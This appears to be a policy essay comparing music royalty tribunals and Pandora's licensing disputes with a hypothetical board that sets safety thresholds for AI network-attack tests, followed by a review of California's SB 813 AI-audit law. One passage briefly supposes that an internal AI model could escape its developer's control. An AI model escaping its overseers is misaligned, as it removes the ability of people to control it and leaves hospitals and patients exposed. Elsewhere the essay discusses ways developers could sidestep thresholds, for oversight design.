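Some developer will probably appeal anyway. The statute should let the court send a faulty threshold back to the board while leaving it in force, unless the threshold is clearly beyond the board's powers. If the court does suspend it, the last lawful threshold is a poor substitute where models have improved since the board set it, so the staff should be able to set an interim threshold within thirty days, based on fresh tests.

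## What happened when only part of the market was regulated?

A royalty tribunal can set a sensible rate on time and still have little effect on what a streaming service pays overall. The service needs several permissions for every song, and American law controls the price of only some of them. Lichtman, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, calls the result a seesaw, because when a regulated price falls, the owner of an unregulated right can ask for more.

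### Eighty plus twenty

Suppose a radio-style service pays 80 cents for recordings, at a rate the Copyright Royalty Board sets, and 20 cents for musical works, at a price it negotiates. The Board cuts its rate to 70 cents so that services will have more money to invest. But the service was willing to pay a dollar in total, so the songwriters can now ask for 30 cents. If they get it, the Board has moved ten cents from labels and performers to songwriters, and the service is no better off. Lichtman compares this to a government forcing down the price of right shoes and the price of left shoes then rising.

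The songwriters would need all the bargaining power to gain the full ten cents. If they and the service split it, the musical works would cost 25 cents and the service would keep five. The example also simplifies the law, since federal judges can set the fees of ASCAP and BMI under the antitrust decrees. It fits on-demand streaming better, because the labels there negotiate their own price, which is much higher than the songwriters'. A tribunal that cut songwriters' royalties to help a new service might therefore mostly help the labels. That weakens Victor's case for using low statutory rates to help new technologies get started.

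Private contracts can also redirect royalties after a service has paid them. Congress gave featured artists 45 per cent of what SoundExchange collects because it wanted performers to have a fair share. But an artist who took an advance may have promised to repay it out of future royalties, and that promise still binds the artist when SoundExchange pays.

### Moving to an unregulated society

Songwriters can also leave ASCAP or BMI for a society that no decree covers. Global Music Rights, which opened in 2013, has only about 90,000 compositions, but they include work by Bruce Springsteen, Drake and Bruno Mars. Hit songs now have four or more writers on average, and a service with permission from three of a song's four writers still cannot safely play it if Global Music Rights represents the fourth.

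Lawsuits have closed some of this gap. A group of television stations spent more than five years and $16 million on a case against SESAC, the other small society, before SESAC agreed in 2014 to binding arbitration over fees. Radio stations later won similar terms from both societies. Streaming services cannot use any of these settlements.

Music Choice, a digital music service, told the Justice Department that SESAC raised its fees when songs moved to it from ASCAP and BMI, and that the two larger societies did not lower theirs to match. Music Choice pays all these fees, so it had an interest in making that claim. Copyright owners answer that Amazon, Apple and Google have plenty of bargaining power. Songwriters who lost their Spotify income in a dispute might also go back to ASCAP or BMI.

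### What slows the effect

Statutory licences are partly meant to save the cost of making thousands of deals. Lichtman argues that this cost also helps to preserve the rates that tribunals set. If the Board cut songwriters' royalties, labels could not raise their own prices until their current contracts with the services ran out. To undo the official split of royalties between singers and session musicians, somebody would have to write, update and enforce a contract with each of them.

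In 2021 a group of songwriters published an open letter complaining that singers were demanding credit, and therefore royalties, for songs they had not written. Lichtman suggests that a false credit lets a singer collect part of the songwriter's money without the trouble of a contract, though he accepts that vanity or reputation could also explain the practice.

Lichtman sketches two reforms but does not press for either. Congress could merge the rights, so that a service would buy one licence for each song and a tribunal could control the whole price. Or it could regulate everything that is now unregulated, by putting SESAC and Global Music Rights under a rate court, widening the statutory licences, and banning contracts that undo the official split. The second reform would require the government to set many more prices and police many more deals.

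### The Board's one attempt to measure it

The Copyright Royalty Board has tried only once, in Phonorecords III, to predict how raising songwriters' royalties would affect what record labels charge. Richard Watt, an economist for the publishers and songwriters, had calculated the ratio in which labels and songwriters should split streaming royalties. The Board could raise the songwriters' rate, but reaching that ratio also required labels to accept less, and the Board could not set their rates. Watt predicted that labels would accept less anyway, because services that paid more for songs would have less left for recordings.

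Two of the three judges accepted this. Judge Strickler, who dissented, mocked the idea that the major labels would quietly give up millions of dollars. The D.C. Circuit told the Board to reconsider the question. When it did, with one new member, the Board conceded that the theory was "rife with assumptions". Lichtman thinks the parties had not given the judges enough information to understand the effect.

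The Board never had to settle the question, because its final rates came too late for labels to change their prices in response. A proper test would have compared the labels' contracts before and after a change in the songwriters' rate, but those contracts are secret.

### Why publishers wanted to leave

The Pandora cases give better evidence because judges published many of the prices. Pandora paid more than half its revenue for recordings and about four per cent for musical works. *Toward an Efficient Licensing and Rate-Setting Regime* (2016), a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, gives the example of Pharrell Williams's "Happy". Pandora played it more than 43 million times in the first three months of 2014 and paid $56,000 for the recording and $2,700 for the musical work.

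Publishers could not cite this gap in court because Section 114(i) of the Copyright Act barred rate courts from considering recording royalties when they set songwriters' performance royalties. ASCAP and BMI had asked for the rule in 1995, when Congress created the digital performance right in recordings. They feared that services had only so much money for royalties and would pay the labels by cutting the songwriters' share. But the Board later set recording rates many times higher than songwriters' rates, and the rule then stopped songwriters from citing them.

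The publishers looked for a way around the rate court instead. Judge Denise Cote describes what they did in the Southern District of New York's *United States of America v. American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers* (2014). In 2010 EMI, one of the four largest publishers, threatened to leave ASCAP. The next April, ASCAP's board let members withdraw only their digital rights, so that ASCAP would still license their songs to radio stations and restaurants while the publishers bargained with Pandora themselves. Six songwriters on the board abstained. Songwriters trusted ASCAP to divide the money equally between writers and publishers, and feared that publishers would keep advances for themselves. The publishers replied that higher prices outside ASCAP would become evidence for higher rates in court.

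EMI withdrew first, and Sony and Universal followed. BMI gave in to the same pressure, effective January 2013. Universal asked for a clause that would have raised its price if Pandora's payments for recordings reached certain levels. It later dropped the idea, but the request shows how a private deal could still base prices on a comparison that Congress had kept out of court.

### Two judges and the same deals

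In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. Pandora Media, Inc* (2015), Judge Louis Stanton of the Southern District of New York recorded the prices Pandora agreed to pay. The table converts each price to the rate BMI would receive if all its works were licensed at that price. Sony's 2013 price, for example, would have come to five per cent of Pandora's revenue if every publisher had charged it. BMI had about 45 per cent of the market, so its equivalent rate would be 2.25 per cent.

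| Licence | Period | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| BMI's standard licence | 2005 to 2012 | 1.75% |
| Sony and EMI | 2013 | 2.25% |
| Universal | July to December 2013 | 3.38% |
| Universal | 2014 | 3.83% |
| Sony and EMI | 2014 | 5.85% |
| BMG | Two years from July 2014 | 1.81% |

The figure in the last row is low because BMG, a smaller publisher, had already returned to BMI. Pandora could have played BMG's songs at BMI's price without any deal.

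Pandora also tried to use a gap in the rules. In June 2013 it bought a radio station in Rapid City, South Dakota, hoping to qualify for the 1.7 per cent rate that AM and FM broadcasters paid, but neither judge allowed it.

#### Cote's 1.85 per cent

Cote set ASCAP's rate at 1.85 per cent for 2011 to 2015. ASCAP had asked for it to rise to three per cent and cited the Sony and Universal deals as evidence. Cote found that Pandora had not made those deals freely. Pandora had repeatedly asked Sony for a list of its songs, so that it could remove them if talks failed, but Sony had not supplied one. Without the list, Pandora had to shut down, risk damages of up to $150,000 for each song it played without permission, or accept Sony's price. Universal supplied a list, but only under a confidentiality agreement that, as Cote read it, stopped Pandora from using the list to remove songs.

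She also found that Sony, Universal and ASCAP had not behaved like competitors. Sony, for instance, had threatened to sue ASCAP if it signed with Pandora. The Second Circuit upheld the rate in May 2015 in *Pandora Media v. American Society of Composers, Authors & Publishers*.

#### Stanton's 2.5 per cent

Three weeks later Stanton set BMI's rate at 2.5 per cent for 2013 to 2016. Unlike Cote, he had evidence from Pandora's deals for 2014, which Pandora signed in December 2013, after the parties in her case had finished exchanging evidence that November. By then Pandora had lists from both publishers. If the missing lists had driven up the earlier prices, the new prices should have been lower, but they were higher.

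Stanton also relied on emails in which Pandora's executives discussed how much each catalogue mattered. The executives removed BMG's songs in a day, because songs that BMG alone controlled made up about one per cent of plays, but they paid Universal's price. Stanton wrote that fear of copyright claims never came up in the emails. That seems too strong, since in one of them an executive weighed the extra $3.4 million a year for Universal against the cost of "the inevitable law suit".

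The emails show that Pandora valued the large catalogues, but a buyer can value something highly and still have no real choice about buying it. Pandora's former chief executive had told the Federal Trade Commission that the company could not survive without Sony's and EMI's songs together. In Web IV, the Copyright Royalty Board refused to let the power of sellers with must-have catalogues set the price of recordings. Stanton called the December deals free-market prices, though he added that 2.5 per cent would be reasonable even if those prices were substantially discounted. That rate was 35 per cent below Universal's price for 2014 and 57 per cent below Sony's.

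The ASCAP and BMI rates for Pandora overlapped for three years, and the two societies were about the same size. On yearly revenue of $600 million, Pandora would owe ASCAP $11.1 million and BMI $15 million. The publishers' strategy therefore worked for BMI but not for ASCAP, largely because the two judges had seen different deals.

#### All in or all out

Both judges had already ruled that the decrees did not allow a partial withdrawal, but they disagreed about what happened to the withdrawn songs. Cote held that the songs stayed with ASCAP, which had to license them to Pandora. Stanton held that a song withdrawn from digital services left BMI completely. A publisher that wanted to bargain alone with Pandora would therefore also lose BMI's licences to every radio station and bar. By the end of March 2014, Sony, EMI, Universal and BMG had suspended their withdrawals from BMI.

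#### The end of section 114(i)

In 2018 the Music Modernization Act replaced section 114(i) with a narrower rule, which lets a rate court consider recording royalties when it sets songwriters' rates for digital services but not for broadcasters. The Yale comment had argued that repeal could help services as well as songwriters, because the old rule also stopped a court from holding down songwriters' rates because recordings already took most of a service's money. But a court that considers recording royalties still cannot change them, so one royalty can still rise when the other is held down.

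### A threshold that applies only at release

If the network-attack board's threshold of two successes applied only to publicly released models, a developer that kept a model with three successes for its own research would need no safeguards.

Developers can both use a model internally and sell it, so the rule would push work inside the company only where the two uses compete for something scarce, such as chips. Say an hour on one chip earns $12 from customers and is worth $10 to the developer's own research. If the safeguards cut the income from customers by a quarter, to $9, the developer does better to use the chip for research. The board's rule would then have moved the model's work inside the company, where the safeguards did not apply.

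*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reported that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills also attributed the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models. A threshold that applied only at release would not have covered those models.

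Mills's report is much weaker evidence than the Pandora contracts, which show publishers leaving a regulated market and charging more outside it. Mills described a debate rather than a decision, and the staff were worried that the models were unsafe, not trying to avoid a rule. Keeping a model inside the company may also reduce the danger, because the criminals whom hospitals fear cannot rent an unreleased model. The model could still escape its developer's control, or an employee could misuse it, and nobody knows how much these risks offset that reduction. Lichtman's example avoids this difficulty because everything in it is measured in cents.

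#### Other ways round the threshold

According to Mills, some people want companies to keep their strongest models in-house and offer outsiders access through products for business and science. A developer might sell a hospital a security audit that the developer's internal model carries out. The audit might not count as a release because no customer would give the model instructions, but the model would operate inside the hospital's network for a week.

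Two more gaps are guesses based only on the music record. A developer could release the model first in a country with no threshold, where a criminal could use it to attack a hospital in the board's own country. If private organisations ran the test, the developer could also choose the organisation whose mock network was hardest to break into, much as a songwriter can choose a society that no rate court controls.

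#### Closing the gap

Lichtman's idea of one licence for the whole song suggests one test for all uses of a model. The developer would run the test when training ended, before its own staff used the model, and the score would determine the safeguards for each use. A model that succeeded three times would need identity checks before release. For use inside the company, it might need a block on internet access and a record of everything it did. One drawback is that inspectors would have to see confidential research to enforce this.

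Stanton's all-or-nothing ruling suggests a way to make developers comply. A developer that wanted to sell any model in a country would have to apply the safeguards to its internal models and foreign releases too. This would work best in a large market. Publishers returned to BMI because they could not afford to lose all its customers. A small country with the same rule might find that developers could do without its market, as Pandora did without BMG.

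The board should also collect the figures that the Copyright Royalty Board lacked. Developers could report every quarter how much chip time each model used inside the company and for customers. Suppose the board lowered its threshold from two successes to one. If the internal share of chip time then rose from 20 to 35 per cent for models with exactly two successes but stayed at 20 per cent for models with none, the board would have good evidence of a seesaw. If both shares rose equally, the cause would probably be something else.

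## Where does the comparison between royalties and safety thresholds fail?

Several of the lessons from music are weaker for AI because a royalty divides money between two sides that deal with each other, while a safety threshold mostly protects outsiders. If the Copyright Royalty Board sets a royalty too low, streaming services keep money that songwriters should have received. If the network-attack board sets its threshold too high, criminals may get a model that can break into hospitals, and the patients whose records they steal aren't the developer's customers.

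### Who would argue against the developers?

The hearings in Web IV were informative because each side could pay people to find mistakes in the other's evidence. Developers would pay people to look for mistakes in any evidence for a lower threshold, but patients could not do the same with the developers' evidence, because each has little at stake until an attack happens and most would never hear of the board.

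Hospitals and banks could do part of the job, but they also buy AI products. A hospital chain that wants a cheap assistant for its staff may worry more about how much safeguards add to the price than about a threshold of four. Rival developers might expose flaws in one another's tests, but they would all prefer fewer duties.

Insurers may come closest to SoundExchange's role. A cyber-insurer pays when an attack succeeds, has records of past claims and can afford experts. But it does not pay for losses that nobody insured, such as the distress of a patient whose diagnosis appears online. It can also respond to more attacks by raising its premiums.

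According to the Copyright Board of Canada, in 1999–2000 Canada's Commissioner of Competition could ask the Board to examine an agreement between a copyright collective society and a user if it seemed contrary to the public interest.

The Board itself also acts for one kind of absent party, the owner of a published work whom nobody can find. It can license the work and set a fee that the owner may later claim. In *Compulsory Licensing and Administrative Procedures in Canada*, Vancise (2018), who chaired the Board from 2004 to 2013, writes that it has always seen this as acting in the owner's place, which is not easy. From 1990 the Board granted 297 of these licences and refused only twelve applications with written reasons. It turned down many others informally, sometimes because its staff had found the owner, so the figures do not show that it neglected absent owners. But the Board both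 represents the owner and decides the case. The network-attack board would do better with a separate public advocate who had testers and a right to appeal.

Royalty tribunals have absent parties too, since listeners rarely appear. Department of Justice Canada's *Copyright Act* (1985) now requires the Board to consider the public interest as well as the price a willing buyer and seller would agree on. Streaming services also roughly represent listeners' interests, because they lose subscribers if royalties push up prices. But if a criminal uses a developer's model to attack a hospital that was never a customer, the developer loses no subscribers unless the attack damages its reputation.

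### Canada's dispute over public-interest groups

Under an earlier directive, the Copyright Board of Canada could let anyone intervene in a case if it found the contribution useful, but it would normally refuse if the intervention would unduly delay the proceedings. Critics said that in practice the public was shut out. In a submission to a 2017 government consultation, the law professor Michael Geist recalled that the Board, when asked about access some years earlier, had replied that the public "don't really belong there". CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic, wrote in its own submission that it had intervened in courts at every level but had never been able to help the Board. It wanted to argue points of law without having to produce evidence on rates.

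Geist also wanted commercial parties to pay into a fund that would let public-interest groups appear and hire experts. Canada's telecommunications regulator already had such a scheme, with the larger companies bearing the cost.

In November 2018 the lawyer Gerald Kerr-Wilson told a parliamentary committee why the Board had kept these groups out (Standing Committee on Industry, Science and Technology, *Evidence*, 2018). He said the Board began as a substitute for bargaining between a buyer and a seller, which left no room for anyone else. But he said that "the board now does policy" and that it is often the first to decide important copyright questions. He would admit other groups to those cases, though not to every argument about the price per square foot of background music. Kerr-Wilson represented telephone and cable companies, which probably expected public-interest groups to take the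 users' side.

Vancise describes a case that supports Kerr-Wilson's point about policy. Canada charges a levy on blank recording media to pay for private copying, and in 2003 the Board extended it to the memory inside MP3 players. A federal appeal court overturned that decision, and later overturned the Board's attempt to apply the levy to the players themselves. Before setting a rate, the Board had to decide whether the law required buyers of a new device to pay at all.

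#### New rules, and an unexpected beneficiary

The 2019 amendments added the public interest to the Board's criteria, along with "any other criterion" that it considers appropriate. Casey Chisick, a copyright lawyer, had welcomed the first addition in testimony to the Standing Committee on Industry, Science and Technology, but he feared that the second would let the Board discard the parties' evidence in favour of factors nobody could predict. A legislature that told the network-attack board to consider "the public interest" and nothing more specific would create the same problem.

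Rules on interveners followed in 2023. Canada Gazette's *Copyright Board Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2023) lists what the Board must weigh:

- whether the person has enough of an interest in the case
- whether they would add something useful and different
- whether they would harm another party's position
- whether they would get in the way of a fair and quick hearing

Anyone else can send the Board a letter, which it must consider. The rules did not create a fund. All seven comments on the published draft came from collecting societies, broadcasters, and telephone and cable companies.

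Two years later, Apple used the rules to reduce its part in a case about music in online games. As an objector, it had to answer questions and supply evidence. It asked to become an intervener instead, which would let it see the record and make arguments at the end. SOCAN protested that Apple could then argue its case while keeping market data to itself. The Copyright Board of Canada's *Ruling of the Board CB-CDA 2025-103* (2025) granted the request. The case manager accepted in good faith Apple's statement that its game services did not need SOCAN's licence, and noted that SOCAN could still ask for specific information. He also quoted a 1993 judgment that an agency acting in the public interest can hardly refuse to hear the public.

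So a principle about hearing the public helped one of the world's largest companies disclose less. The network-attack board could avoid this by requiring any developer that wants to argue about the threshold to hand over its test results, whatever its formal status. This wouldn't burden a patients' group, which would have no test results.

Kerr-Wilson's line between pricing and policy would not help the network-attack board, because almost all of its decisions involve policy. Even setting the number of test runs involves policy, because a dangerous model is more likely to pass by luck when there are fewer runs. The board would need to admit public-interest groups to all its cases, and it would have to seek them out. In 2024 three associations of community radio stations told the Copyright Board of Canada that they had not been notified of a proposed tariff (*Non-Commercial Radio Reproduction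 Tariffs*, 2024), and a rural clinic would be much easier to miss than they were.

### Errors that nobody can refund

When a royalty turns out to be wrong, somebody can usually pay the difference. In 2012 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that downloading a song is not communicating it to the public. Vancise reports that SOCAN had to return about C$13 million because it did not control the right to make copies.

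The size of a royalty error also has a limit. According to the Canada Gazette, all the tariffs the Board certified in 2020 were worth C$662 million, so a ten per cent error in each would have cost about C$66 million. By comparison, in 2024 criminals used stolen login details to break into Change Healthcare, which processes payments for American hospitals, and took data on about 190 million people. The attack cost the company's owner roughly US$3 billion.

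Some royalty errors do permanent damage too. A small internet station that closes because the rate is too high will not reopen when a court lowers it. A safety threshold that is too strict can also do irreversible harm. If the safeguards lock out a technician who would have found a security flaw in a hospital's network, criminals may find it first.

Irreversible harm is therefore possible on both sides, and the amount on each side depends on the safeguard. An identity check lets the technician in after some paperwork, so a low threshold hinders defenders only slightly. A filter that refuses all requests about breaking into networks would stop the technician as well as the criminal. The board has a stronger case for a threshold of one if the safeguard is an identity check than if it is a blanket filter.

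### Nobody sells an acceptable risk

Royalty judges can start from deals made for similar rights. A board setting safety thresholds for AI would have no such deals, because nobody sells the right to expose a hospital's patients to a slightly greater risk of attack.

One reply is that royalty judges set prices for imaginary markets anyway. In Canada, the legal test is what a buyer and seller would agree to if they had all the relevant information and were free of outside constraints, which is never true of real buyers and sellers. At the Kernochan Center's symposium, Strickler described another adjustment, from the internet radio case after Web IV. The record labels feared the power of Apple, Amazon and Google, so they charged Spotify less to keep it in business as a counterweight. This discount had about half the effect of the 12 per cent cut that the judges had made in Web IV to allow for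 competition.

That adjustment was sophisticated, but it started from a price that Spotify actually paid. The network-attack board would have no price to adjust. The limits that developers publish show which safeguards they can afford, and patients have never agreed to those limits.

Markets put a price on some dangers. Suppose workers accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job with an additional one-in-10,000 chance of death. Ten thousand of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. US regulators use estimates of this kind to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. But unlike these workers, patients usually don't know about the risk that an AI model adds, and nobody pays them to bear it.

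The legislature could supply the missing figure. Suppose it required safeguards for any model likely to add more than ten successful attacks on hospitals a year. The board would then calculate:

expected attacks = attempts per year × success rate on the test × realism factor

The realism factor is the success rate of attacks on a real hospital divided by the success rate on the mock network, so it is 0.2 if a real hospital is five times harder to break into. With 500 attempts a year, a model that succeeds in a tenth of its test runs would then add ten attacks a year. With 1,000 attempts, a model that succeeds in one run in twenty would add the same number. Better evidence can correct experts' estimates of the number of attempts and the realism factor, but it can't show that ten attacks a year is the right limit, so elected politicians should choose that limit and defend it. Royalty judges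 mostly avoid such a choice, because under the market standard the right price is the one a competitive market would reach.

### A threshold needs engineers

A royalty of 17 cents means the same to every service that pays it, but a safety threshold of "two successes in ten" is meaningful only for a particular mock network, which somebody has to build, repair and update.

Tariffs also have to work in practice. Vancise recalls that the Canadian Board, after deciding a case but before announcing the result, would consult the parties to make sure the terms were workable. In one online music case, its staff negotiated with the parties for many months. The network-attack board could also consult developers before announcing a decision, and ask how long they need to set up identity checks.

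But the Canadian Board mostly left technical evidence to the parties. It can appoint independent experts, but according to the Canada Gazette it has rarely done so. The network-attack board could not do this, because the developers would have most of the experts. It would need its own engineers, with authority to fix the test without a hearing.

That authority needs a limit because changing the test can change the threshold. If the engineers add defenders to the mock network, a model that used to succeed three times might succeed only once and escape safeguards, though it is no less capable. Running the same models on both versions would show which score on the new test matches two successes on the old one, and the board should then vote on that score in public.

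### The case for private standards

Some legal scholars would leave AI standards entirely to private bodies. In *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025), Alexander Mueller and Christopher Yoo of the University of Pennsylvania argue that voluntary standards are the best realistic way to govern AI, though not an ideal one. They favour multistakeholder bodies that work by consensus, as many internet standards groups do.

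Their first argument is expertise. Companies see failures firsthand, and some pay new AI researchers as much as $800,000 a year, which governments cannot match. Their second argument is adaptability. European officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act assuming that each system would have one use. Then ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers had to rework the draft to cover general-purpose models.

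The article also warns against standardising too early. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization, backed by many governments, planned a complete design for computer networks that proved too complicated. A looser group of engineers approved only designs that already worked, and its protocols became the basis of the internet. Mueller and Yoo fear that an untested AI standard would give only an illusion of safety. The network-attack board should take this seriously, and could try its test on a dozen existing models before adopting a threshold. But a long wait for a better test could do patients great harm, whereas the wait for better network protocols did little.

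#### Would anyone adopt a strict standard?

Mueller and Yoo think that competition helps to select good standards. Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth as the way to connect devices to local networks because it was faster and reached further. But the people who chose Wi-Fi benefited from its speed themselves, whereas a developer that adopts a strict safety threshold pays for it while most of the benefit goes to hospitals. Mueller and Yoo concede that some standards impose costs without any immediate return, and they rely on lawsuits, public criticism and the threat of regulation to make companies adopt them.

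These pressures look weak in the case of cyber-attacks. A hospital that sued would have to show which model the criminals had used. The threat of regulation depends on the government being able to regulate competently, which Mueller and Yoo doubt.

The article acknowledges the risk of industry capture. Large companies employ people who do nothing but standards work, while charities struggle to find the time and money to attend. Some critics say that a small group of companies that sell web addresses has too much influence over ICANN, the body that manages those addresses. The article responds that chip makers, cloud companies and model developers have different commercial interests. On the network-attack threshold, though, all three would probably gain if more models reached customers sooner.

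Their best remedy is to require consensus within each group of participants. Otherwise, a body could declare a general consensus even if charities made up 15 per cent of its members and most of them objected. Under this rule, hospitals could stop developers from raising the threshold from two successes to four. However, developers could also block a cut from two to one, leaving the old threshold in force as models improved. The network-attack board could require every group's consent to relax the threshold, but not to tighten it.

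#### What the law adds

Royalty tribunals act under statutes, and courts can correct them, but their tariffs do not always bind both sides. This narrows the contrast with voluntary standards. In a dispute over photocopying at York University in Toronto, Authors Alliance (2021) and the law professor Ariel Katz asked for permission to argue that an approved tariff limits what a collecting society may charge but cannot be imposed on users. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled later that year that the university did not have to accept the tariff. But anyone who refuses a tariff and copies without permission can be sued for infringement, which gives many users a reason to pay.

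A developer that ignores a voluntary safety standard usually faces no such lawsuit, because it doesn't need anyone's permission to release a model. Mueller and Yoo note that courts may treat compliance with a standard as evidence of reasonable care, and that the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that falsely claim to comply. Neither helps much against a developer that never promises to follow the standard.

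Court review also forced the American royalty judges to give notice of new rules and explain their decisions. A hospital that loses an argument in a private standards body can usually only complain or leave. Private engineers could still draft the test, and a public board could adopt it after its own trials, much as royalty judges adopt settlements. The board would then have to defend the threshold in court.

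### Which lessons carry over?

The comparison is weakest on how to find the right number. Lessons about procedure transfer best, because companies try to influence a public decision in similar ways whether it sets a price or a threshold.

| Lesson from royalties | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a new rule in draft before adopting it | Yes | Nobody can answer a proposal they have not seen |
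| Make parties disclose connected deals | Yes | A private deal can hide why a company agreed |
| Decide a product's class before its owner benefits | Yes | Companies prefer the more lenient class in both fields |
| Let rival experts test the evidence | In weaker form | Developers have no natural opponent with equal resources |
| Learn from private agreements | In weaker form | They show what companies can do, not what is safe |
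| Adjust the figure automatically | In weaker form | No public index measures how well models attack networks |
| Watch for effects outside the regulated market | In weaker form | Nobody can add up risks as easily as payments |
| Aim for the result a market would reach | No | Patients take no part in the market |
| Keep the old figure during a dispute and settle up later | No | Money cannot restore a patient's privacy |

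Canada already applies the lesson about connected deals. Under the 2023 rules, a society and an objector who jointly ask for a rate must file all their agreements covering the same or similar uses. The network-attack board could copy that rule almost word for word.

The lesson about rival experts needs the most adapting. George Johnson could challenge the 9.1-cent royalty because he was a songwriter who knew what it cost him. Most patients will never know that an AI model helped to steal their records, so the board cannot expect one of them to complain. Paying for an opponent would have improved the royalty hearings, but the network-attack board should not hold a hearing without doing so.

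## How do the AI bodies being set up now measure up?

California, the European Union, the White House and some developers have begun to set up outside checks on advanced AI. None has created a public board that sets a pass mark on a cyber-attack test, but each arrangement covers part of the network-attack board's job. The royalty tribunals' troubles suggest asking, for each one, who appoints the people in charge, who pays them, who may object, how the rules change, and how long it takes.

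### California's SB 813

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The bill initially offered legal protection, in March 2025, to developers who submitted to private checks, but the signed law kept almost none of that protection.

#### The shield in the first draft

The first draft of California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, write safety standards and certify the AI models that met them. The attorney general would have chosen these bodies for three years at a time. Certification would have been voluntary. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, explains that, as a reward, a certificate would have defeated any claim for injury or property damage unless the company had caused the harm intentionally.

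The analysis gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then kills a pedestrian, the family cannot sue the company or the developer.

The draft also had a problem with capture. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and expected only a handful of organisations to qualify. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one certifier but could not have modified a certifier's plan. Each certifier would have audited its own independence. Certifiers competing for developers' business would have had a reason to lower their standards, which the committee's staff called a race to the bottom.

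Supporters thought government could not do the job alone. *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, quotes Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor, praising the mix of private expertise and public oversight. Dean Ball, who had proposed a similar scheme of private certifiers, said agencies as they now work would struggle to keep up with AI. That is a good reason to use private testers, but it does not explain why a developer that passes their tests should be shielded from lawsuits.

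#### What became of the shield

McNerney weakened the shield in April 2025, after the committee's criticism. Under the revised bill, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, but an injured person could have rebutted this with evidence. People who sue for negligence have to prove carelessness anyway, so the revision probably gave developers much less protection than the first draft.

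The bill's official summaries, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces version by version, stop mentioning the presumption after January 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides only that an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can tell a jury that its model passed an audit, and the jury can decide how much weight to give that fact. Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group that opposed the first draft, had argued in 2025 that courts could already weigh a company's compliance with safety standards.

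Patients keep their right to sue, but developers have lost most of their reason to take part, and the law does not require audits. Some demand for auditors may come from Illinois, whose governor signed a law in July requiring annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A developer that needs an auditor for Illinois could hire one that California has approved.

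#### The commission that disappeared

For most of 2026 the bill also contained a public commission, the closest California came to something like the network-attack board. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes seven members with four-year terms. The governor would have appointed five:

- one from an AI business with more than 100 workers
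- one from a smaller AI business
- an academic who studies AI safety
- a representative of civil society
- a representative of workers

The attorney general and the president of the state's accountancy board would have filled the other two seats. The commission would have written standards for AI auditors and reviewed them at least once a year. Industry would have held two of the seven votes, a much smaller share than the publishers' ten of fourteen at the Mechanical Licensing Collective. Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the governor had too much power over appointments, and McNerney agreed to let each house of the legislature make one appointment.

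The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough about medicine, banking, transport and every other use of AI. That is a fair objection to a commission with no staff, but a weaker one if the commission uses specialist working groups, as the committee's analysis suggested. McNerney removed the commission on 24 August, six days before the final vote.

#### What the state will decide, and when

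The state's Government Operations Agency now has until 1 January 2028 to publish the rules for designating independent verification organisations. The agency will decide who is qualified to check AI models, but each applicant will propose its own tests and measures. If one organisation treated two successes on a network-attack test as dangerous and another tolerated four, a developer could hire the more lenient one.

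The developer may pay the testing organisation a market-rate fee, provided the fee does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an organisation that wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer. The agency must set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. It must consult other groups only "as appropriate", so a hospital, for example, has no clear right to be heard. The 2026 drafts required a review of the rules at least once a year, but the final law requires one "regularly".

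A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell a covered audit in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report auditors' misconduct, and auditors' fees will help fund the scheme. Earlier drafts set the date at January 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it. According to the final summary, the law bars job talks only during the audit. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and start negotiating a job with the developer within days, unless the state treats that as a breach of the law's general rules on independence.

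The designation rules are due almost sixteen months after the signing, and the register almost twenty-eight. By comparison, AI models in 2026 took about eight months to go from first beating the UK AI Security Institute's small test network to beating its hardest one.

#### The software industry's objections

In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, McNerney presented the law as a flexible, voluntary framework that would give the public independent assessments of AI. The investment group Omidyar Network had supported the version with a commission because the state would set the goals and independent experts would check whether AI systems met them. The enacted law keeps the experts but drops the state's standards, so only half of that argument still applies.

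The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed the bill even after it no longer included the commission. It thought a state scheme was premature because AI auditing is a young field and California has not decided which uses of AI need an audit. In a letter on AB 1405 that the Assembly committee quotes, other trade associations complained that AI auditing lacked standards and a framework for auditors' conduct. But somebody has to create these, and if legislators wait for them to appear, large developers will go on checking themselves.

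Two of the Alliance's other objections are stronger. The law does not require a verification organisation to have any minimum experience, accreditation or independently tested method. It also lets courts consider audits under "identified" standards without explaining who identifies a standard or how. The Alliance feared that companies would buy audits only to protect themselves in court, which would make a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. For hospitals, that pressure might be the law's most useful effect. The Alliance preferred that companies assess their own high-risk products, which would leave patients with no independent tester.

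### Europe's standards and its code

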